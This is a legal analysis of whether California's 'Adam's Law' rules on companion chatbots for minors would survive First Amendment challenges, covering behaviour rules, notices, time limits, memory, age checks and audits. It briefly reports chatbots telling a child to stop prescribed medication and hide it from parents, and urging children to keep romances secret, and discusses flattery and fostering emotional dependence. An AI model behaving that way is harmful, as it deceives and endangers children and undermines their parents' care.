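An operator would rely on *Brown*. Teenagers have always had love stories, and some video games let the player date the characters. Adam's Law exempts video game characters, within limits, so a game character may be able to court a 14-year-old when a chatbot app can't. Justice Scalia treated that kind of gap as a reason to strike down a law. California could answer that a player usually courts a character as part of a story, while a companion chatbot responds to the child herself and stores what she told it. The distinction is sensible, but the Court in *Brown* gave little weight to interactivity, and there is little evidence that affectionate messages from a chatbot harm children.

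The rule on special understanding seems designed for sentences like "Nobody knows you the way I do." It is less clear how it applies to a maths tutor that has worked with a pupil for months and tells her that it knows how she learns. The rule against encouraging "reliance on the companion chatbot for emotional support" has a more serious problem, because it seems to cover "You can talk to me whenever you're upset," which is roughly what a children's helpline promises in its advertisements. The rule reflects California's view that children should take their troubles to people. That is probably good advice for most of them, but it is still an opinion, and it may be bad advice for a boy who is awake at two in the morning because his parents are fighting.

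The flattery rule is the least likely of the fourteen to survive a constitutional challenge. It forbids excessive praise but not excessive criticism, so a chatbot may call a girl's drawing worthless but not a masterpiece. The terms "excessive" and "disproportionate to the context" also give operators almost no way to tell which praise is banned. Courts demand more precision when a law regulates speech, and the Ninth Circuit found "materially detrimental" too vague in California's design code. This weakens the argument California could make that judges routinely apply words like "excessive" to police force and noise. There is also little evidence that flattery does children lasting harm.

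### Breaks, adult help and secrecy

The attorneys general also collected reports from parents. In one, a chatbot told a child to stop taking prescribed psychiatric medication and explained how to hide this from the child's parents. In others, bots with adult personas told children to keep a romantic relationship secret. Two of the fourteen rules address such cases directly. A chatbot may not discourage a child from taking a health or safety concern to a professional or "appropriate adult", and it may not encourage a child to get around parental controls or hide their use of the chatbot.

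Both rules are one-sided, since a chatbot may recommend openness but not secrecy. Yet they have better support in the older cases than the rules on affection do. The Court recognised in *Ginsberg* that the law may help parents raise their children, and Scalia suggested in *Brown* that a state might enforce a decision that parents have already made. Setting a parental control is such a decision. A less restrictive measure also seems unlikely to work, because parents can't respond to a danger that their child has learned to conceal.

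The hard cases are those in which a parent mistreats the child. A girl whose father hits her may need to hide the conversation in which she asks for help. The exception for information about abuse should allow a chatbot to explain how to hide it safely. A violent father isn't an "appropriate adult", so the chatbot can send her to a school nurse instead. A court that reads both provisions generously will probably uphold the rules.

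A third rule forbids a chatbot to discourage breaks or suggest that the child "needs to return frequently". The ban on discouraging breaks targets chatbots that try to make a child feel guilty for saying goodbye, and a state could defend it as a limit on pressure. The ban on suggesting frequent returns would also apply to a chatbot that teaches Spanish and tells a pupil to come back every day to practise vocabulary, as a good human tutor would. Books with cliffhangers and games with daily rewards also encourage children to come back, so the state would have to explain why it restricts only chatbots.

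### Solicitations and advertising

For the rules on commercial speech (mostly speech that proposes a sale), the Senate Judiciary Committee relied on the leading case, *Central Hudson* (1980). A state may ban advertising that is misleading or promotes something unlawful. To restrict other advertising, it needs a substantial interest, and the restriction must directly advance that interest without going further than necessary. This test is a form of intermediate scrutiny.

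One rule forbids asking for gifts or purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". If a chatbot tells a child that it will leave her unless she buys it a virtual rose, the threat is probably misleading, and the state can ban it outright. An operator might argue that some such requests are true, because a child who has used up her free messages has to pay to continue. The operator can still tell her the price under this rule, so having to leave out the relationship is a small burden.

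The other rule concerns advertisements inside a conversation. The committee compared them to discovering that your best friend was paid to recommend a restaurant. It considered the March version of the bill narrowly tailored even though that version banned all product advertising in children's chats. The final law allows recommendations that the child requests and some labelled advertisements. The committee also thought clear prohibitions of this kind avoid the vagueness that undid parts of the design code.

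An operator's best precedent is *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, in which Vermont had barred drug companies' marketers from using doctors' prescribing records but let others use them. California similarly lets an operator use a child's conversation to run the service but not to target advertisements. The comparison isn't very close, because doctors are professionals who can judge a sales pitch, and Vermont's aim was partly to weaken a message it disliked. California is protecting what children confide to a chatbot that acts like a friend, and its restriction applies whatever the advertiser is selling.

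### What "reasonable measures" changes

In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a Los Angeles bookseller under a law that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they didn't know the contents. The Court reasoned that under such a law, booksellers would sell only books they had inspected, and the public would lose access to lawful ones. That reasoning applies even more strongly to a chatbot operator, which can't inspect any reply in advance, but the "reasonable measures" standard largely avoids the problem.

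Requiring reasonable measures doesn't make the rules neutral, however. To comply with a rule against flattery, an operator still has to decide which replies are flattering and train its chatbot to avoid them. The judge in *NetChoice v. Griffin* treated Arkansas's rule on harmful "design" as content-based even though it set a similar standard of care.

The law doesn't specify which measures are enough, so a company whose chatbot gives one forbidden reply in 10,000 conversations might be doing excellent work or being negligent, depending on what other companies achieve. A negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could cost up to $50 million. A cautious operator might therefore stop its chatbot from discussing feelings with anyone under 18, and a court would count that loss of speech against the vaguer rules.

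### If output is not protected speech

If a higher court accepts the Assembly staff's theory and also rejects the child's right to receive the output, California will need only a rational reason for each rule, and the disputes about viewpoint and tailoring will no longer matter. California has such a reason for all fourteen rules, including the one on flattery.

If a chatbot's replies had no free-speech protection, operators could still challenge the rules as vague, because that claim rests on the right to due process. But courts tolerate more vagueness in business regulations than in speech rules, so the ban on "excessive praise" would have a fair chance of surviving, and the one on "severe emotional harm to others" perhaps a slightly worse chance. The analysis of the advertising rules would change least. A person usually writes an advertisement, or at least decides to sell something with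 it, so it would still be commercial speech. An operator that scripts a character's romantic lines by hand could similarly argue that those lines are protected because a person wrote them.

### "Do you love me?"

Suppose a 15-year-old girl has talked to a chatbot every evening for a month and asks whether it loves her. If it answers "Yes, I love you", it probably breaks two rules, because it claims an emotion and expresses romantic interest. If it answers "I care about you more than anyone does", it also claims an emotion, and possibly a special relationship. "I'm an AI, so I don't love people the way a person does, but I'm happy to keep talking" seems lawful, although a strict prosecutor might argue that "happy" claims an emotion. "Nobody knows whether something like me can love" is also lawful, because the chatbot claims no emotion or relationship.

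California's strongest argument is that the girl sincerely wants to know a fact about a product, and that the company profits if the product gives her the answer she hopes for. She may act on that answer, for example by turning down a boy at school or telling the chatbot things she would otherwise tell her sister. The law forbids only an answer that the company has no basis for giving. The chatbot may still be kind, explain what it is and discuss love for as long as she likes.

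The operator would reply that the 15-year-old asked the question and has a right to hear an answer the state didn't choose. She has read love stories and knows she is using an app, and the same words would be fiction if the chatbot had been playing Mr Darcy. The operator would add that the state can't show that hearing them injures her, and that the state allows only answers that fit its view of what machines are. A company that fears penalties will also choose the coldest reply, which might hurt a lonely girl more than a warm reply would.

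The state has the better argument if the chatbot answers yes outside any story, because a false or unsupported claim about a product has much less constitutional value than a romance, but the operator has the better argument if the child set up the scene. The hardest case is "I care about you", which people say so routinely that many readers wouldn't take it as a claim about anyone's inner life.

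### The prospects of each group (author's analysis)

| Rules | If output is protected speech | If it is not | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscene and abusive sexual material | Very likely to stand | Very likely to stand | The First Amendment doesn't protect most of this material, though "sexual abuse material" needs a narrow reading |
| Encouraging suicide or self-harm | More likely than not to stand | Very likely to stand | The rule is one-sided, but it protects children's lives and restricts little of value |
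| Encouraging drugs, alcohol, disordered eating or harm to others | Likely to fall in part | Likely to stand, except perhaps "severe emotional harm" | Some of the wording covers good advice |
| Diagnosing or treating | Likely to stand if a court reads it narrowly | Very likely to stand | It is viewpoint-neutral and resembles licensing, but could block basic health information |
| Claiming to be human | Likely to stand | Very likely to stand | The claim is false and can mislead a customer |
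| Claiming to be conscious or capable of emotion | Uncertain | Very likely to stand | A court could see an unsupported product claim or a disputed opinion |
| Simulating romance | Uncertain | Very likely to stand | The rule is clear, but *Brown* protects interactive fiction and proof of harm is weak |
| Claiming special understanding; encouraging emotional reliance | More likely than not to fall | Likely to stand | The rules favour one view of where children should seek support |
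| Excessive flattery | Likely to fall | More likely than not to stand | It is vague and one-sided, with little evidence of lasting harm to children |
| Discouraging adult help; urging concealment | Likely to stand | Very likely to stand | The rules support parents, and an exception protects abused children |
| Discouraging breaks; urging frequent returns | Uncertain | Very likely to stand | The first half targets pressure, but the second covers ordinary study advice |
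| Solicitations and advertising | Likely to stand | Likely to stand | Commercial speech gets a more lenient test, and the rules are specific |

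## Testing the rules on notices, time, memory, age and audits

Adam's Law also regulates the notices children see, how long they can chat, what a chatbot remembers, how operators deal with age, and how they assess and report on their products. No court appears to have ruled on these duties by early December 2026. But judges have ruled on similar duties for social media and other websites, so these duties have more relevant case law than the fourteen behaviours do.

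### The lenient test for factual notices

A law that makes a company deliver a message must normally pass strict scrutiny. The main exception comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that women injured by a contraceptive device would owe him no legal fees if they lost their cases, but he didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could make him add this, because a business has little constitutional interest in withholding a fact about its own services. A state can require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information of this kind if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome.

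*National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018) limits that exception. California required two notices from centres that counsel pregnant women against abortion. Licensed clinics had to tell clients that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion, and unlicensed centres had to disclose that they had no licence. The Court ruled for the centres on both notices, 5–4. The exception didn't cover the first notice because it concerned the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion is a controversial subject.

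The second notice was factual, but California hadn't shown that clients were confused, and the burden was heavy. A centre with a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have had to add a 29-word statement in as many as 13 languages. The majority said it wasn't questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings, but it didn't explain how to recognise them.

### Health warnings on social media

A 2024 Colorado law required social media companies to give users under 18 research-based information about how social media affects the developing brain and young people's health. A company could design its own system or use a pop-up. The pop-up had to appear after an hour's use in a day, or during use between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and then at least every half-hour. Judge William Martínez blocked the law in *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the District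 of Colorado, 2025).

Colorado argued that the notices were commercial speech because social media companies trade a service for users' attention and data. Martínez looked at the notices themselves rather than the business. The notices didn't advertise anything, they concerned social media in general, and no company has a financial reason to discourage its own customers. They also required companies to express opinions on a subject of scientific and political concern.

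*Zauderer* therefore didn't apply, and the law failed strict scrutiny because Colorado could have informed children itself or encouraged companies to do so voluntarily. The state replied that school lessons can't replace a notice at the moment of use, but it offered no evidence that a notice would work better.

Martínez did not decide whether a state can require a notice that reads only "You have been here for an hour." He read the law as requiring health information even in the timed pop-up. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Throws Support Behind Colorado Amid Challenge* (2026) instead describes the law as a choice between health information and notices about time. So does the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which took the other side in the appeal.

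On appeal, Colorado defended its notices as "factual, research-based information", according to MediaPost's *Colorado Battles Tech Group Over Media Warnings* (2026). The Center for Democracy and Technology and other groups called the message "neither factual nor uncontroversial" in a brief described in MediaPost's *Digital Rights Watchdogs Blast Colorado Warning Label Law* (2026). The Washington Legal Foundation's *NetChoice v. Weiser* (2026) reports that Colorado's attorney general dropped the appeal on 2 December 2026. If so, the injunction stays in force, but no appeals court will review the reasoning behind it in this case.

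Minnesota's law goes further. According to NetChoice's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), platforms must show users of all ages a warning at every visit, and users must acknowledge the potential for harm before they can continue. Hoodline's *Tech lobby slaps Minnesota with lawsuit over social media warning popups* (2026) quotes the state's sample wording, "Warning: Social media use may negatively impact your mental health."

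Hoggard (2026) reported in *Minnesota social media warning label law blocked* that the law was on hold on 1 July 2026, the day it was due to take effect. In August the state was still asking the judge to reject the challenge, according to MediaPost's *Minnesota Presses Judge To Reject Challenge To Warning Label Mandate* (2026).

New York's legislators compared their warning labels to the ones on tobacco and alcohol in findings published by the New York State Senate. Foster (2026) announced in *NetChoice Sues New York* that NetChoice had sued on 13 November 2026. Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* reports that NetChoice relies on the Colorado injunction. The comparison with tobacco is flawed because cigarettes aren't speech and because researchers have much better proof that smoking causes cancer than that social media causes depression.

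California's AB 56, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is more carefully worded. MediaPost's *Gavin Newsom Signs Bill Requiring Social Media Warning Labels* quotes the label, which attributes to the US Surgeon General a warning that social media may benefit some young users but "is associated with significant mental health harms and has not been proven safe". NetChoice sued in October 2026, arguing that the state can't make companies "act as a mouthpiece", according to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*. Apparently no judge had ruled by early December on whether the Minnesota, New York or California label is constitutional.

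AB 56 is the hardest of the four to predict because each part of the label may be literally true, and the Ninth Circuit has ruled both ways on such warnings. In *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), it let a city require phone shops to tell customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allow. But in *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), it rejected a cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate because almost no other regulators agreed with the agency behind the warning. The Surgeon General's view has wider support. Still, a 14-year-old may read "associated with" as "causes", and researchers haven't established causation.

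### What an operator must tell a child

Adam's Law requires operators to notify children periodically during long conversations that they are dealing with an AI system, but it doesn't require a health warning. The notice states an undisputed fact about the product the child is using, not about the effects of a whole industry, and the company doesn't have to criticise its own service. The notice also corrects a mistake that a human-like chatbot can cause, much as Ohio's rule did for Zauderer's clients.

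An operator could follow Martínez and argue that the notice isn't commercial, since it may appear during a conversation about poetry. Even if a court agreed, *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988) would help California. In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of the money they had raised went to charity, but it noted that a state could require them to disclose that they were professionals. Asking for donations is fully protected speech, so *Riley* suggests that a state may require a short, accurate statement about who is speaking even outside commerce.

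The frequency of the notice could cause trouble. A permanent line at the top of the screen hardly burdens an operator, but a spoken notice every five minutes would ruin a bedtime story. However, the law leaves the interval and format largely to the operator, so an operator that chose badly would struggle to blame the state.

SB 243 also requires operators to disclose that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors, and Adam's Law doesn't repeal that requirement. Suitability is a judgment, so this disclosure is closer to a health warning. In 2009, at an earlier stage of the *Brown* case, the Ninth Circuit rejected the large "18" label that California wanted on violent games. The chatbot disclosure is much milder, and a judge might accept it as a caution that hardly anyone would dispute.

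Break reminders fall between the AI notice and a health warning. "You have been chatting for an hour" is a fact about the child's own use, while "You should take a break" is advice, though few people would object to it. Adam's Law requires "usage reminders" without prescribing any words, so an operator can just report how long the child has been chatting. The Colorado problem would arise if officials required the reminder to also explain why long conversations are bad for children.

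A crisis referral doesn't fit *Zauderer* neatly, because it directs the child to someone else's service, which was one of the defects of the notice in *NIFLA*. But the existence of a crisis line is not controversial, and the operator provides the referral in response to a risk of suicide or self-harm. Colorado's argument about the moment of use is also much stronger here, because a link can offer help right after a boy writes that he wants to die, and a poster at school can't. California would have a good chance of winning even under strict scrutiny, although nobody knows how often young people use these referrals.

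These notices raise a compelled speech question even if a court rules that AI output isn't speech, because companies whose products aren't speech, such as toaster makers, can also object to printing the state's opinions on their packaging. That ruling would mainly help California argue that its notices are ordinary product labels.

### One hour at a time, two hours a day

The closest precedent for California's limits is Virginia's default limit of one hour a day on social media, which a federal judge blocked in February 2026. Virginia lost partly because its law exempted services that mainly offer news, sports or entertainment. California defines companion chatbots by what they can do, such as sustain a relationship, which looks more like Florida's definition of social media platforms by their features.

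The exclusions weaken this argument. A video game character is exempt only if it can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or hold a conversation unrelated to the game. If the developer let the character talk about grief, the time limits could apply. An operator would compare this to the Nebraska law's exemption for career sites, which made that law content-based. The operator could add that "human-like" replies and "social needs" also describe what a chatbot says. California would compare its exclusions to SB 976's exemption for shopping and reviews, which the Ninth Circuit considered neutral.

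The state also has a tailoring problem that would be hard to fix by redrafting the rule. A time limit on all conversations applies regardless of subject, but it also stops a girl who has spent two hours on algebra from getting help with an essay. If California limited only emotional conversations, the rule would better fit the evidence on mental health, but it would depend on the subject and therefore face strict scrutiny.

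The limits have gaps as well. A child who reaches the daily limit can move to another company's chatbot, and the law doesn't specify how long a break must last before a new one-hour session begins. These gaps wouldn't necessarily make the limits fail intermediate scrutiny, but California would still need some reason for choosing two hours. The most helpful evidence would show that long sessions harm children whatever the topic. If only certain conversations cause the harm, the limit looks much like Virginia's.

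### Memory and notifications

The rule on memory is easier to defend because it restricts the information a chatbot may use, not the subjects it may discuss. In his August 2026 order on personalised feeds, Judge Davila held that ranking posts by a user's past behaviour probably isn't expressive, and a state could say the same about storing a child's earlier conversations. An operator would answer that memory changes the chatbot's own words, whereas a feed only reorders other people's posts. It would also cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, the case about doctors' prescribing records.

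The burden on the child is small. A 15-year-old who is writing a fantasy novel with a chatbot has to explain the plot again every evening, though she can paste in yesterday's chapter. Once she turns 16, she can reopen the old conversation.

An operator that turns memory on by default for 16- and 17-year-olds needs safeguards. It can stop the chatbot from using memory to continue conversations on topics the operator considers risky, which requires judging content. But the law also accepts technical controls, such as a limit on the number of exchanges, so the operator can avoid those judgments.

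A case over limits on chatbot memory may depend on whether memory makes children more dependent. The main trials of chatbot use didn't compare chatbots with and without memory. Memory might also help a chatbot detect that a child has become more hopeless over several weeks. California has partly addressed this concern by letting operators use information needed for the child's safety.

Limits on push notifications have a worse record in court. SB 976 restricted notifications during school hours and late at night, according to EPIC's *NetChoice v. Bonta*, but Davila blocked that rule in 2024. Adam's Law goes further and turns notifications off at all hours by default.

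The state could cite *Rowan v. Post Office Department* (1970), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law that let householders stop unwanted mail. But householders made that choice themselves, whereas California makes it for the child. The default is more like the law in *Lamont*, which required Americans to ask for communist mail, except that a child also needs a parent to make the request.

*Lamont* isn't a perfect match either, because the child can open the app and read the message at any time. The operator will probably cite a reminder to revise for tomorrow's test, and the state will probably cite a midnight message reading "I miss you." Evidence on which kind operators send, and on whether notifications lead children to use the app compulsively, would help a judge decide.

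### What a parent's permission changes

A parent can change all four defaults, but the rulings on Virginia's time limit and on like counts show that an override won't be enough to make the defaults constitutional. The override helps most under intermediate scrutiny, where the state doesn't have to choose the least restrictive method.

Under strict scrutiny, the override could even help a challenger. In *United States v. Playboy*, the Supreme Court preferred a system in which parents could ask their cable company to block sexual channels. Fewer than 1% of subscribers had asked, but the government hadn't shown that a well-publicised system would fail. Adam's Law requires operators to promote parental controls through reminders and tutorials. A judge might ask why California didn't try promoting the controls first, without changing the default settings.

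California would need evidence that parents don't use optional controls even when they know about them. Some companies have adopted protective defaults voluntarily. NetChoice points out, for example, that TikTok sets a one-hour daily limit for users aged 13 to 17. This shows that such a limit is practical, but also that the state might achieve part of what it wants through encouragement, without a legal order.

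The override does little for a teenager whose parents won't link an account. An emancipated 17-year-old may be worse off, because the law's definition of "parent" excludes hers, so apparently nobody could change her settings until she turned 18. By contrast, the requirement that parents be able to switch off access for a child under 16 should survive a constitutional challenge, since it enforces a decision the family has made.

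### Checking ages or restricting everyone

By itself, the rule that gives adults the children's version if an operator doesn't check ages would be very hard to defend. Michigan once made it a crime to sell anyone a book that might corrupt young people, and in *Butler v. Michigan* (1957) the Supreme Court struck down the law because it left adults with only what was fit for children. An adult using the children's version of a chatbot gets two hours a day, no memory and no romantic role-play. Once the operator knows that a user is an adult, the wording appears to let it change only the default settings, not the limits on what the chatbot says.

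California will reply that operators can avoid this by checking ages. For many adults, the check will use a birthday they have already entered on their phone. But an adult who opens a chatbot in a browser may have to show ID or let software estimate her age from her face. *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* supports that burden only for material that minors have no right to see. Most of what a companion chatbot writes is lawful for minors, so the Nebraska ruling against age checks is a closer match for a general chatbot.

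California can rely on the Ninth Circuit's March 2026 ruling on the design code to defend its rules on selling personal information, but not its ban on simulated romance. The design code's alternative to estimating ages affected only privacy, while the alternative in Adam's Law also restricts what a chatbot tells adults.

A company also has the right to exclude children on its own initiative. But if the law leads most operators to exclude them, a 16-year-old would lose lawful conversations along with harmful ones, and a court might count that lost access as part of the law's burden on children.

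The outcome may depend on how well the devices' age signals work. Operating systems must start collecting ages in January 2027, six months before most of the duties begin, so some evidence should exist when the duties take effect. The burden on adults will be slight if the signals cover nearly all of them, but California will need a much better justification if millions have to show a licence for everyday uses such as getting help with a cover letter.

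### Telling a parent

The duty to alert parents is narrow because it covers only imminent threats of suicide or self-harm, and the operator can offer a crisis line instead.

The duty to send alerts should survive a constitutional challenge, because states already require doctors and teachers to report suspected child abuse, and the parents' dashboard that the Nebraska judge left in force reveals far more than an alert would.

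The advance warning to children is more likely to discourage them from speaking. The operator must tell a child with a linked account that a parent may be notified of content or behaviour indicating "potential risks to the child's safety or well-being", a much broader standard than an imminent threat. A 14-year-old who wants to ask whether he might be gay, or what to do about his mother's drinking, may read the warning and decide not to ask anyone.

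The operator could reduce this problem by explaining exactly when it sends alerts. The law also forbids an alert that risks serious harm to the child, but an operator usually won't know which parents are dangerous. A challenger would have the best case with evidence of many false alarms, or of children hiding suicidal thoughts because of the warning.

### Risk assessments, safety policies and audits

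The risk assessments are among the law's duties most vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. They closely resemble the design code's reports, which the Ninth Circuit blocked because companies couldn't write them without judging content. The court said the reports required "highly subjective opinions about content-related harms to children", as the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado noted when it relied on the ruling. An operator assessing "severe" psychological harm to a "reasonable child" would also have to consider what its chatbot tells children. Like companies under the design code, it must then take steps to reduce the risks it finds.

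California's main answer is that an operator would assess its own product, not other people's articles and videos. A company can test whether its chatbot encourages a simulated teenager to starve herself, just as a car maker tests brakes. The law also covers financial harm, privacy and discrimination, and the operator can assess many of those risks without judging ideas. A court could block the part on psychological harm and keep the rest. The state's argument is much stronger if output isn't protected speech, because the assessment would then be an ordinary safety test.

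The closest precedent for the published child safety policy is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California had required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and what they did about them. The Ninth Circuit held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies reveal their opinions on contentious subjects. The court suggested milder alternatives, such as requiring companies to disclose whether they moderate a category but not to define it.

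A description of how an operator checks ages or limits advertising is much less contentious, and a court might treat it as factual information about a service. Explaining how the chatbot is "designed to prevent" emotional harm comes closer to the reports in *X Corp.*, but the law requires only a high-level account, so an operator could probably list its safeguards without defining emotional harm. The duty has a good chance of surviving if the attorney general accepts such a list, but *X Corp.* would apply much more closely if he demands that the company explain which conversations it considers harmful.

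The audits depend partly on the other rules. An auditor can check whether an operator turned off notifications just by looking at the settings, but checking its measures against excessive flattery requires deciding what counts as excessive. If a court strikes down the flattery rule, California can't use audits to enforce it.

Publishing audit results raises another problem. In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), a federal appeals court rejected a rule that made companies state publicly that their products hadn't been found free of minerals that finance war in Central Africa. An operator might similarly object to posting that its chatbot endangers children. But the operator has to post only a high-level summary of what an independent auditor found, and the full report stays confidential. A neutral account of which controls the auditor tested should be easier to defend than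 a phrase the state chose.

The first audits aren't due until 2029, so courts may have ruled on the underlying duties by then. Other parts of the law, such as the requirement to test whether children can find the safety controls, concern how the product works and raise few First Amendment problems.

### The test and precedents for each duty (author's analysis)

The table assumes that AI output is protected speech or that children have a right to receive it.

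| Duty | Likely test | Best precedent for the state | Best precedent against it | Fact most likely to decide it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI notice | *Zauderer* | *Riley*, on disclosing professional status | *NIFLA*, on burdensome notices | How much the notice interrupts conversations |
| Usage reminders | *Zauderer*, if they only report time | *Zauderer* | The Colorado injunction | Whether the state requires a health message |
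| Crisis referrals | Uncertain, perhaps strict | *Zauderer*, by analogy | *NIFLA*, on advertising others' services | Whether referrals get children to help |
| Time limits | Intermediate, or strict if the definition is content-based | The SB 976 ruling on private accounts | The Virginia injunction | Whether long use is harmful whatever the subject |
| Memory off | Intermediate | Davila's order on feeds | *Sorrell* | Whether memory increases dependence |
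| Notifications off | Intermediate | *Rowan* | Davila's 2024 injunction | What the notifications contain and how children respond |
| Age checks or the children's version for all | Intermediate or strict | *Free Speech Coalition* | *Butler* and the Nebraska ruling | How many adults must show ID |
| Parental alerts | Intermediate | The Nebraska ruling on the parents' dashboard | *Lamont*, on discouraging readers | Whether the warning stops children from seeking help |
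| Risk assessments | Strict for psychological harm | *Zauderer*, if a court sees a factual product test | The 2024 design code ruling | Whether operators can assess harm without judging ideas |
| Published safety policy | *Zauderer* for facts, strict for opinions | *Zauderer* | *X Corp.* | How much explanation the state demands |
| Audits and summaries | Depends on the rule audited | *Zauderer* | *X Corp.* and *National Association of Manufacturers* | Whether the summary reports facts or judgments about speech |
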